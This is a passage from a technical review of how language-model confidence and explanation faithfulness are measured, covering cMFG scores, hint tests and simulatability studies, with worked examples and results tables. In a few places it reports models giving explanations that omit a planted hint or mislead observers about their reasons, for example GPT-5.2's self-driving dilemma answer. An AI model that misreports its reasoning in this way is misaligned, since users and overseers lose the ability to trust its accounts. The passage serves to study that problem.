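so a system with a positive score must be right more often than its threshold requires. On NQ-Open, the selector beat the original filter but still scored below zero on average over the two thresholds. The system would have done better by never answering.

When the source of questions changes, an operator can keep coverage constant without grading any answers by resetting the threshold so that the same share of the new questions passes. Fisch and colleagues set their thresholds this way, on unlabelled data. But this doesn't control the error rate among the accepted answers, which the operator can measure only by grading answers to the new questions. Suppose the limit is 10% and 18 of 100 randomly chosen accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample would contain 18 or more errors only about 1% of the time, so the operator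 should raise the threshold or stop the system, then recalibrate it on the new questions.

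## Measuring whether stated confidence matches internal confidence

When a model's confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, abstaining to avoid errors also withholds many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. The paper proposes that models instead give doubtful answers with a hedge that reflects how sure they are. This helps only if the hedge matches the model's internal confidence, and measures of faithful calibration test whether it does.

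### Scoring one answer

For an answer that makes a single claim, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Stated and internal confidence both run from 0 to 1. For a longer answer, the evaluator scores each claim and averages the gaps between the two. Yona and colleagues (2024) use a second language model to extract the claim and score its decisiveness, so "August 1961" gets a higher score than "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure". They measure internal confidence as the share of 20 further sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. *MetaFaith* adapts this to longer answers by checking each claim against every sampled response and giving half credit when a response neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

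Suppose signal B in the running example is the confidence that the model's wording conveys, and the evaluator samples 20 more answers to two of the questions:

| | Answer 5 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | wrong | right |
| Stated confidence | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Samples that agree | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Faithfulness | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Squared error against the grade | 0.92 | 0.004 |

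Answer 5 is wrong but faithful, because the model would make the same mistake almost every time and its wording conveys that certainty. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues calls such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. Answer 7 is right, but the model sounds sure when it would probably answer differently if asked again, so the answer is unfaithful. The Brier score, which uses the squared errors in the last row, would reward answer 7 and penalise answer 5.

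The judge must give accurate values as well as rank phrases correctly, because the formula subtracts one number from another. Judges have improved at this. *MetaFaith* tested the 2024 scoring method on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation of 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for its own method. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.88 for short answers and 0.63 for longer texts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

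That judge's mean squared errors still imply a typical error of 0.14 for short answers and 0.19 for longer texts. Errors in either direction widen the measured gap for a faithful model, so if they follow a bell curve, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 0.89 on short answers and 0.84 on longer texts. The examples in the judge's prompt also seem to mix two scales. A scientific claim with the word "likely" is rated 0.27, while a claim with "probably" is rated 0.69. The first rating may reflect how forceful the sentence sounds, and the second how probable readers think the claim is.

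### Scoring a whole model

The simplest overall score is the average faithfulness of all the answers, but it depends heavily on how often the model's internal confidence is high. Suppose a model's internal confidence is 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.15 on ten, and it never hedges. Its average faithfulness is still 0.87.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal-width bins of internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin and then average the results across bins. They call this score conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). In the example, only two bins contain answers, and their average is 0.55. The ten doubtful answers now count as much as the 90 confident ones, which makes it fairer to compare models that are unsure about different numbers of questions.

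A cMFG of 1 means that the wording matches internal confidence at every level. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence, which averages 0.5 over the ten bins. The 2024 paper also gives 0.5 for random decisiveness. That is correct if the model chooses between complete certainty and complete doubt with equal probability, but decisiveness spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.67.

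A constant hedge scores even higher. If a model describes every answer as "about even", the average gap is 0.25 and cMFG is 0.75, but a reader can't tell which answers have low internal confidence. ECE has the same weakness, which is why signal A gets a perfect ECE. Evaluators should therefore also report the rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, which a constant hedge can't improve.

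Many models score below 0.75. In the 2024 experiments, GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they didn't hedge. The best score with a prompt that asked for hedging was 0.70. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a prompt designed to make their hedges more faithful. On a modified version of the score, cMFG*, GPT-5 averaged 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 over ten datasets.

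cMFG is hard to interpret when a model's internal confidence covers only part of the scale. If internal confidence never falls below 0.6, six of the ten bins are empty, and counting them as zero would give even a perfectly faithful model a score of 0.4. cMFG\* instead sorts the answers by internal confidence, divides them into bins with equal numbers of answers, and weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers. It ignores any part of the scale outside the model's range.

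This avoids empty bins, but a model that never hedges no longer necessarily scores 0.5. If its internal confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, its cMFG* is 0.8. A few unusual answers can also distort the result. Suppose a model never hedges, and 990 of its 1,000 answers have internal confidence between 0.8 and 1, while the other ten are between 0 and 0.2. With ten bins, the lowest bin contains those ten answers and 90 of the others, and it covers about four fifths of the range. The 90 confident answers dominate its average, so cMFG* is about 0.77. Averaging only the occupied bins of the original score would give 0.50.

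### Faithful calibration in reasoning models

Gani and colleagues use cMFG* to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. They compare decisiveness with internal confidence at each step, then average the results over the chain. Their seven models are:

- an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (called R1-8B below)
- QwQ-32B
- the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters
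- Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each with and without training on reasoning chains

The five datasets are AIME (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning problems). The researchers estimate internal confidence in three ways:

- **Hidden states:** a method called RCC compares the hidden states of neighbouring steps to decide which tokens matter, then averages the probabilities of those tokens. The result for each step is 40% its own value and 60% the running value from earlier steps.
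- **Token probabilities:** DeepConf takes the five most likely tokens at each position and averages −ln(probability). When one token dominates, the other four have tiny probabilities and the average is high. The researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1.
- **Sampling:** the model restarts from the beginning of a step and writes ten continuations. Internal confidence is the share that a judge finds consistent with the original step. To save computation, the researchers check at most 20 steps per chain.

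These are the results for R1-8B with the standard prompt, using hidden states:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.779 |
| MuSR | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.767 |
| AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.788 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.404 | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.762 |
| HLE | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.760 |

The model's accuracy falls from 0.628 on AIME to 0.063 on HLE, but its cMFG* only falls from 0.788 to 0.760. On HLE, its average decisiveness and internal confidence are both around 0.7, even though it gets 94% of the questions wrong. Faithful calibration is therefore a poor proxy for calibration against correctness.

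However, the table doesn't measure how well calibrated the final answers are, because decisiveness and internal confidence are averages over reasoning steps. Many steps restate the problem or do routine algebra, and the model can be rightly sure of them even if its final answer is wrong. An internal confidence of 0.71 on HLE doesn't mean the model puts a 71% chance on its answer. Testing the calibration of final answers would require measuring stated and internal confidence on the final answer alone.

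Averaging can also hide a mismatch in the step that matters most to the user. Suppose a chain has 40 steps, and the wording matches internal confidence perfectly in the first 39. If the last step gives the answer with a decisiveness of 1 and an internal confidence of 0.2, the chain still has a faithfulness of 0.98.

**Reasoning training.** Training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning chains reduced its average decisiveness on SuperGPQA from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, measured from hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, and its cMFG* fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The trained models wrote about ten times as much and often questioned or corrected themselves, but this hesitant style didn't reflect lower internal confidence.

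The high scores before training may be due more to the metric than to the models. On AIME, the original Qwen2.5 7B had a decisiveness of 0.97, an internal confidence of 0.94 and a cMFG* of 0.91. It rarely hedged, which can produce a high cMFG* when internal confidence is also high. In *MetaFaith*, the same model averaged only 0.51 without a hedging prompt, although that test used the original cMFG, measured internal confidence by sample agreement and used other datasets.

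Other comparisons suggest that the kind of training matters. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base as R1-8B, expresses much less confidence than its token probabilities imply. Its cMFG* on HLE was 0.546, compared with 0.785 for R1-8B. Both R1-8B and the newly trained Llama and Qwen models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so training on it doesn't always lead to low scores.

Gani and colleagues also tried prompting the reasoning models to express how certain they were as they reasoned. A stronger prompt told the models that they had precise awareness of their uncertainty and listed phrases with matching probabilities, such as "highly likely (0.87)". This prompt had given the most consistent gains in earlier tests of ordinary language models. In the reasoning models, the average change in cMFG* was close to zero with either prompt. The stronger prompt raised R1-8B's accuracy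 on AIME from 0.628 to 0.772, but the model's cMFG* using hidden states fell from 0.788 to 0.780.

### When estimates of internal confidence disagree

The main weakness of faithful calibration is that different estimates of internal confidence give different results for the same text. These are the average cMFG* scores over the five datasets:

| Source of internal confidence | R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
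| Hidden states | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Sampling | 0.660 | 0.674 |

R1-8B is more faithful according to the first two estimates, and QwQ-32B is slightly more faithful according to the third. The estimates can also disagree about whether a model overstates or understates its confidence. R1-8B's decisiveness on AIME was 0.83. The estimate of its internal confidence was 0.76 from hidden states and 0.73 from sampling, which suggests that the model sounded too sure. The estimate from token probabilities was 0.91, which suggests that the model didn't sound sure enough.

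The estimates also differ in how closely they follow the decisiveness of the wording from step to step. The rank correlation was 0.45 for token probabilities, 0.21 for hidden states and 0.16 for sampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that token probabilities may do best partly because they respond to the wording itself. Their higher correlation therefore doesn't prove that they are the best measure of the model's certainty.

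Some of the disagreement comes from arbitrary choices of scale. The researchers chose DeepConf's divisor of 8 after looking at the range of values in early experiments. A divisor of 10 would lower R1-8B's internal confidence on AIME from 0.91 to roughly 0.73, and the model would appear to overstate its confidence rather than understate it. DeepConf also can't go below 0.20, because five probabilities that add up to at most 1 have an average −ln(probability) of at least 1.61, or 0.20 after dividing by 8. Rescaling changes faithfulness because faithfulness depends on the actual values, but it wouldn't change a rank correlation.

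This weakens an argument by Yona and colleagues (2026), who consider faithful calibration more achievable than separating truth from error because it requires information only about the model, not about the world. But the target is clear only if everyone agrees on what internal confidence is. Yona and colleagues define "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, which makes agreement among samples the natural reference. This definition is useful, but the agreement depends on how randomly the model picks its tokens. If it always picked the most likely token, every sample would be the same and internal confidence would always be 1.

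The choice of reference should therefore depend on what the user needs to know. Sampling whole answers tests whether the model would change its answer if asked again, while sampling individual steps tests the narrower question of whether it would continue the same way from that point. A claim that one model is more faithful than another is more convincing if it holds under several estimates of internal confidence.

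### Whether uncertainty phrases have stable meanings

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Software could then learn how much confidence each phrase indicates and translate it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. The researchers use repeated samples to estimate a model's internal confidence in each sentence, then average the estimates for sentences that contain the same phrase. They then check how well this average predicts the model's internal confidence in new sentences with that phrase.

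The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, but 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So anyone who translates phrases into numbers would need a separate translation for each kind of task.

Even the low errors within a dataset don't show that the phrases are informative. If most sentences have an internal confidence close to 0.8, the average for any phrase will predict new sentences fairly well, even if the model picks its phrases at random. Within a dataset, the averages for different phrases were close together, with a standard deviation typically between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model.

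Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B were fairly consistent across datasets in separating hedged sentences from unhedged ones, but much less consistent in how they ordered the hedges themselves. When the absence of a hedge was counted as a phrase, the average rank correlation of the phrases between datasets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept a stable order, with a correlation of 0.78 after the same change.

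### Whether closing the gap improves calibration and ranking

Models are not generally better calibrated on the datasets where they are more faithful. *MetaFaith* calculated the correlation between cMFG and the Brier score for 16 models and found values from 0.04 to 0.66. A higher Brier score is worse, so the models tended to score worse where they were more faithful, though the link was often weak. The correlations with ECE ranged from −0.31 to 0.58.

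*MetaFaith* also tested whether methods designed to improve calibration against correctness make models more faithful. Temperature scaling raised cMFG in eight of 16 tests and lowered it in five. Two other methods appeared to lower it sharply. With one of them, SAR, which gives more weight to the tokens and sentences that matter most to the meaning, cMFG was between 0.10 and 0.17 in every test, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 without it.

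However, those scores are suspiciously low. If single-claim answers fill all ten bins, cMFG is at least 0.20, even if the wording is always as far as possible from internal confidence. Scores of 0.10 to 0.13 on PopQA, whose questions have short answers, suggest that many bins were empty and counted as zero. If so, a narrow range of confidence values could explain much of the apparent harm.

Liu and colleagues trained models to match their stated confidence to their internal confidence. The model writes several answers to each question and states a confidence for every sentence. Reinforcement learning then favours answers whose stated confidence matches the agreement among the samples. In the full method, an answer that matches well gets extra weight if the model also correctly predicts how faithful its stated confidence is.

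| Model | Method | cMFG* | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| | Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | Full method | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| | *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
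| | Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| | Full method | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The full method improved both faithfulness and the Brier score in these two models. But the training also rewarded right answers and calibration against correctness, so greater faithfulness may not have caused the better Brier scores. Faithfulness and the Brier score also don't always improve together. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave Llama a better Brier score than the full method but a lower cMFG*, and fine-tuning made Qwen more faithful but its Brier score much worse.

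The Brier scores in this table also compare correctness with internal confidence, not stated confidence. After training with the full method, the two kinds of confidence are fairly close, so stated confidence probably has a similar Brier score. The gap is larger for the original models, so the table doesn't show how well calibrated their stated confidence was. The table also doesn't include AUROC, so it can't show whether training made confidence better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

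In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent accuracy and stated confidence internally. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so the difference between two hidden states has a direction. They found an accuracy direction by subtracting the average hidden state for questions with low accuracy from the average for questions with high accuracy. They found a stated-confidence direction in the same way, using questions with high and low stated confidence. The cosine between the two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

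When Qwen2.5-7B only had to rate its chance of solving a problem, the cosine between the directions reached +0.26, indicating weak alignment. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model wrongly uses effort on hard problems as evidence that it is doing well.

The experiment doesn't support that explanation well. The combined prompt asks for the confidence first and the solution second, and the researchers read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written either. The reasoning therefore can't have disturbed the rating. The difference may instead come from the prompt or from how the model prepares for two tasks. The two figures also come from different layers of a single model.

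The researchers then used the confidence direction to correct what the models say. A probe first reads the hidden state and estimates the chance that the model will answer the question correctly. The model then rates its confidence in a separate run, while the researchers add enough of the confidence direction to its hidden states to bring the stated number close to the probe's estimate. The run in which the model solves the problem is left unchanged. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems:

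| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Closing the gap clearly improved calibration in this experiment. But the researchers had trained the probe to estimate whether answers were right, so matching stated confidence to its output should improve calibration almost automatically. Faithful calibration usually means matching stated confidence to the model's own certainty, which does not necessarily improve calibration. A developer with access to the probe could also show users its estimate without steering the model.

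The scores also compare average stated confidence with average accuracy over 50 runs per question. Stated confidence in a single reply would be noisier, and a single answer is either right or wrong, so these Brier scores aren't comparable with those for individual answers.

It is less clear whether steering improved ranking, because these results don't include AUROC. The probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the steered numbers probably help separate easy questions from hard ones. But the probe reads the hidden state before the model starts to answer, so, like the probe that Xia and colleagues tested, it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

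## Measuring explanation faithfulness, and whether confidence predicts it

A model whose wording matches its internal confidence can still give the wrong reasons for its answers. If confident answers tended to come with faithful explanations, a developer could use confidence to decide which explanations to show users. Testing whether they do requires measuring explanation faithfulness separately.

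Asking people whether an explanation sounds right doesn't measure its faithfulness, because an explanation can be persuasive and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people, and from utility, which is how well it helps them achieve their goals. Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its answer, so evaluators check whether the model behaves as its explanation implies.

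### Removing or keeping the cited inputs

Some explanations highlight the words or sentences that mattered most. To test one, the evaluator compares the model's probability for its original answer on three versions of the text:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the probability with the full text minus the probability without the cited words. It should be large.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability with the full text minus the probability with only the cited words. It should be close to zero.

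Suppose a model reads a patient's notes, gives a 95% probability of heart disease and cites the words "chest pain during exercise". Removing those words lowers the probability to 60%, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only those words lowers it to 90%, so sufficiency is 0.05. Some papers, such as *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that a high value is good.

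These scores depend on how many words the explanation cites. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, avoid choosing a number by masking from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with the most important. They measure the area under the curve of lost performance and compare it with the area from masking words at random. Their data are film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences, but the test works on any text the model can classify.

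A similar test for written reasoning cuts the chain of steps short and asks the model to answer immediately. If the model usually gives the same answer after one step as after ten, the other nine may be a justification it added afterwards, or the question may just be easy.

The main weakness of all these tests is that they give the model unnatural inputs. A text with a third of its words missing is unlike the training data, so the probability could drop because evidence was lost or because the text is odd. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident after most of their input was removed, even when the remaining words made no sense to people.

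The scores also depend on the scale of the model's confidence. If a developer applies temperature scaling with T = 2 to the heart disease model, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. Comprehensiveness falls from 0.35 to 0.26, although the model gives the same answers and cites the same words. A difference in comprehensiveness between two models can therefore partly reflect a difference in their calibration. Counting changed answers instead of changes in probability avoids this. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) counts how often the model keeps its answer when it sees only the cited sentences, and subtracts how often it keeps its answer when it sees only the remaining sentences.

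### Planting a hint

An evaluator can also test faithfulness by asking each question twice, once as usual and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is C". If the model switches to C, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The score is the share of explanations for switched answers that mention it.

Any set of multiple-choice questions can be used, preferably with hints that point to wrong answers, which the model is less likely to choose without a hint. Some switches happen by chance, so the evaluator should also repeat the question without the hint. If the model switches to C in 13% of cases with the hint and 3% without it, nearly a quarter of the switches made with the hint would probably have happened anyway.

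*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models change their answers less and less often in response to such hints, which leaves fewer explanations to test. If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and half of the explanations mention the hint, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 7 percentage points. If it changes only 20 answers, the margin is about 22 points. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

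Hint tests also cover only one influence at a time. A model that always mentions when it has followed a user's suggestion may still misreport how it weighs a patient's age against their blood pressure.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Simulatability tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient but not for another who differs only in age. Age must have affected the answer, so a faithful explanation of the first answer should help an observer predict the second.

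Mayne and colleagues use language models as the observers, which they call predictors. Each predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

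NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A value of 1 means that explanations make the model perfectly predictable, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative value means that they make the predictor less accurate.

The results depend on the choice of related questions. If they are too different from the original, the test measures knowledge of the world. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, but its explanation can't help anyone predict whether it will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

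To avoid both problems, the researchers took each related question from a real record that differed from the original in at most two features. They used seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The dilemmas have no fixed features, so the researchers generated those pairs separately. Every question has two possible answers. They tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in total, using five predictors.

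Explanations helped predictors for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, and here are seven of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
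| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger models had higher NSG in the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. The differences between datasets were larger, with NSG averaging 43% on the diabetes dataset and only 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%, meaning its explanations made its behavior harder to predict.

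The last column shows the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, which ranged from 5% to 15%. An explanation gets this label if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The label may be too strong in some cases, because some predictors may already have been wrong before they saw the explanation.

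### What a gain in predictions measures

Only part of the gain comes from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the substitutes still provided about 90% of the gain. This may be because models often decide for similar reasons, or because any sensible account of the case helps a predictor.

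Explanations also reduce the predictors' bias toward expecting the model to change its answer. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. An explanation could cause some of this drop just by making the answer sound firm.

Stronger predictors benefited less. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%) and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%). The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini 3 Flash made only about a sixth as many predictions. An NSG is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which predictors produced it.

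Some predictions fail because models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, not because of the explanation. The researchers estimated the best possible NSG by asking two models each question many times and always predicting the most common answer. The limit was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual scores of about 35%. Randomness therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall, at least for these two models.

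### Stated confidence as a guide to faithfulness

The models in this study also rated their confidence in each answer as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW. Mayne and colleagues pooled all the models and predictors and calculated the gain in prediction accuracy at each level. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement gives the NSG in this table:

| Stated confidence | Share of predictions | Accuracy without explanation | Gain | NSG | Model's answer correct |
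|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 40% | 0.674 | 0.119 | 0.37 | 57.3% |
| MEDIUM | 58% | 0.686 | 0.102 | 0.32 | 58.1% |
| LOW | 2% | 0.594 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 67.8% |

Explanations were more helpful when the model was more confident, even though its answers were no more likely to be right. If answers were spread across the three confidence levels in the same proportions as predictions, confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.49 for correctness, which is no better than chance. An evaluator who tested confidence only against correctness would discard it, although it carried some information about how helpful the explanations were.

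The size of the effect depends heavily on LOW-confidence predictions, which are rare. HIGH and MEDIUM cover 98% of predictions, and their gains differ by only 0.017. LOW results for individual models are also erratic. GPT-5 nano had its highest gain at LOW (0.200), but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.40.

The comparison between HIGH and MEDIUM is more reliable. The gain was higher at HIGH in all eight proprietary models, and the difference was sometimes large, as these examples show:

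| Model | Gain at HIGH | Gain at MEDIUM |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.168 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.133 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.115 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.176 | 0.128 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.092 | 0.117 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.074 | 0.107 |

Of the ten open models, five had a higher gain at HIGH and five at MEDIUM. In Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 1B, the gain was clearly higher at MEDIUM. Stated confidence may therefore help predict how faithful explanations are in more capable models, but a developer would have to check this for each model.

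**Mixed datasets.** Differences between datasets could produce the pattern on their own, even when each model is analyzed separately. Suppose explanations raise prediction accuracy by 0.15 on medical questions and 0.03 on moral dilemmas, whatever the model's confidence. If 80% of HIGH answers but only 50% of MEDIUM answers are medical, the pooled gains will be 0.126 for HIGH and 0.090 for MEDIUM. Confidence would then predict the gain only because it varies with the type of question.

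Pooling could also distort the figures for correctness. Many of the models got more than 80% of the bank marketing questions right, while most did worst on predicting which employees would leave. If models mostly gave LOW confidence on bank marketing, LOW answers would look accurate in the pooled figures even if confidence ranked answers well within each dataset. So it isn't yet certain that confidence tracked faithfulness, or that it failed to track correctness. Separate results for each dataset would help settle both questions.

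When a patient has every sign of heart disease, the model is confident, gives an obvious explanation and answers the same way if one detail changes. Confidence and simulatability would then both be high because the case is clear, not because the model is better at reporting its reasons when it is confident.

Predictors without explanations were slightly less accurate at HIGH confidence than at MEDIUM, which is some evidence against this. But predictors expect the model to change its answer too often, so they may do badly on the cases where it doesn't. Explanations would then help most on clear-cut cases, by making predictors less likely to expect a change. An evaluator could test this by separating the related questions on which the model changed its answer from those on which it didn't. If confidence predicts the gain from explanations only where the answer stayed the same, the explanations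 may be conveying how firmly the model holds its answer more than its reasons for it.

A model that is unsure may answer a related question differently each time, which lowers the highest accuracy any predictor can reach. The small gain at LOW could therefore come from inconsistent answers, even if each explanation was faithful to the answer it accompanied. Sampling several answers to each related question and scoring predictors against the most common one would reduce this problem.

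### Agreement among explanations

A model can be confident in its answer, such as that a patient has heart disease, without being confident in its explanation of why it gave that answer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) studied confidence in explanations, using three older OpenAI models and 100 questions from each of five datasets.

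The models were first asked to state their confidence when explaining their answers, either by scoring the importance of each word or by reasoning in steps. Their stated confidence averaged 94%, with most values close to 100%, so it was little help in deciding which explanations to trust.

The researchers then measured how much a model's explanations agreed with one another. They reworded each question ten times, or sampled five explanations of the original question, and compared the resulting explanations with the first one. For lists of important words, agreement was the share of the top three words that kept the same position. For step-by-step reasoning, it was the share of steps that matched a step in the other explanation.

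Datasets with higher agreement generally had more faithful explanations, both for word lists and, in four of the five datasets, for step-by-step reasoning. The paper concludes that less uncertain explanations are more faithful, but this evidence is weak because it consists of only five dataset averages. With five points, a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction appears by chance about 10% of the time. The averages also don't show whether agreement can identify the more faithful explanations within a dataset, which a developer would need to know.

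For word lists, the measures of faithfulness and agreement also partly overlap. Tanneru and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing important words with synonyms and checking whether the synonyms took the same positions in the new list. They tested agreement by rewording the whole question and checking whether the important words kept their positions. A model that produces stable lists will do well on both, even if the lists have nothing to do with its answers. A hint test or a simulatability test would be a more independent check of faithfulness.

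The same paper reports that explanations were more consistent for correct answers than for wrong ones. But only four of 20 statistical tests on step-by-step reasoning in two of the models showed a significant difference at the 5% level, all in the older model, InstructGPT.

### Explanations that reveal confidence

Atanasova and colleagues (2020) instead tested whether a model's explanations predict its confidence. Each explanation gives every word a score for each possible class. If the scores for the chosen class are much higher than those for the other classes, the model should be confident. The researchers added up these differences over all the words, used the total to predict the model's confidence, and measured the average error. They called this property confidence indication and measured it separately from faithfulness.

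An explanation can reveal a model's confidence without being faithful. Suppose someone takes a faithful explanation of a model's answer about a film review and shuffles the scores among the words, so that "dreadful" gets the score of "the". The total stays the same, so the explanation reveals the model's confidence exactly as well as before. But the wrong words now have the highest scores, and masking them would have little effect on the answer.

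Atanasova (2022) reports in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* that gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, scored best on faithfulness, while occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling were best at indicating confidence. These last three calculate a word's importance from how the model's output changes when words are missing, so it isn't surprising that their scores carry information about confidence.

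In the 2021 study, the same group trained models to produce explanations that indicate confidence. This training brought the explanations closer to those written by people on only one of three datasets. Training for faithfulness did so on two, by up to one point on a 100-point scale. But agreement with people measures plausibility, so neither result shows whether indicating confidence makes explanations more faithful.

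### Whether recalibration makes explanations more faithful

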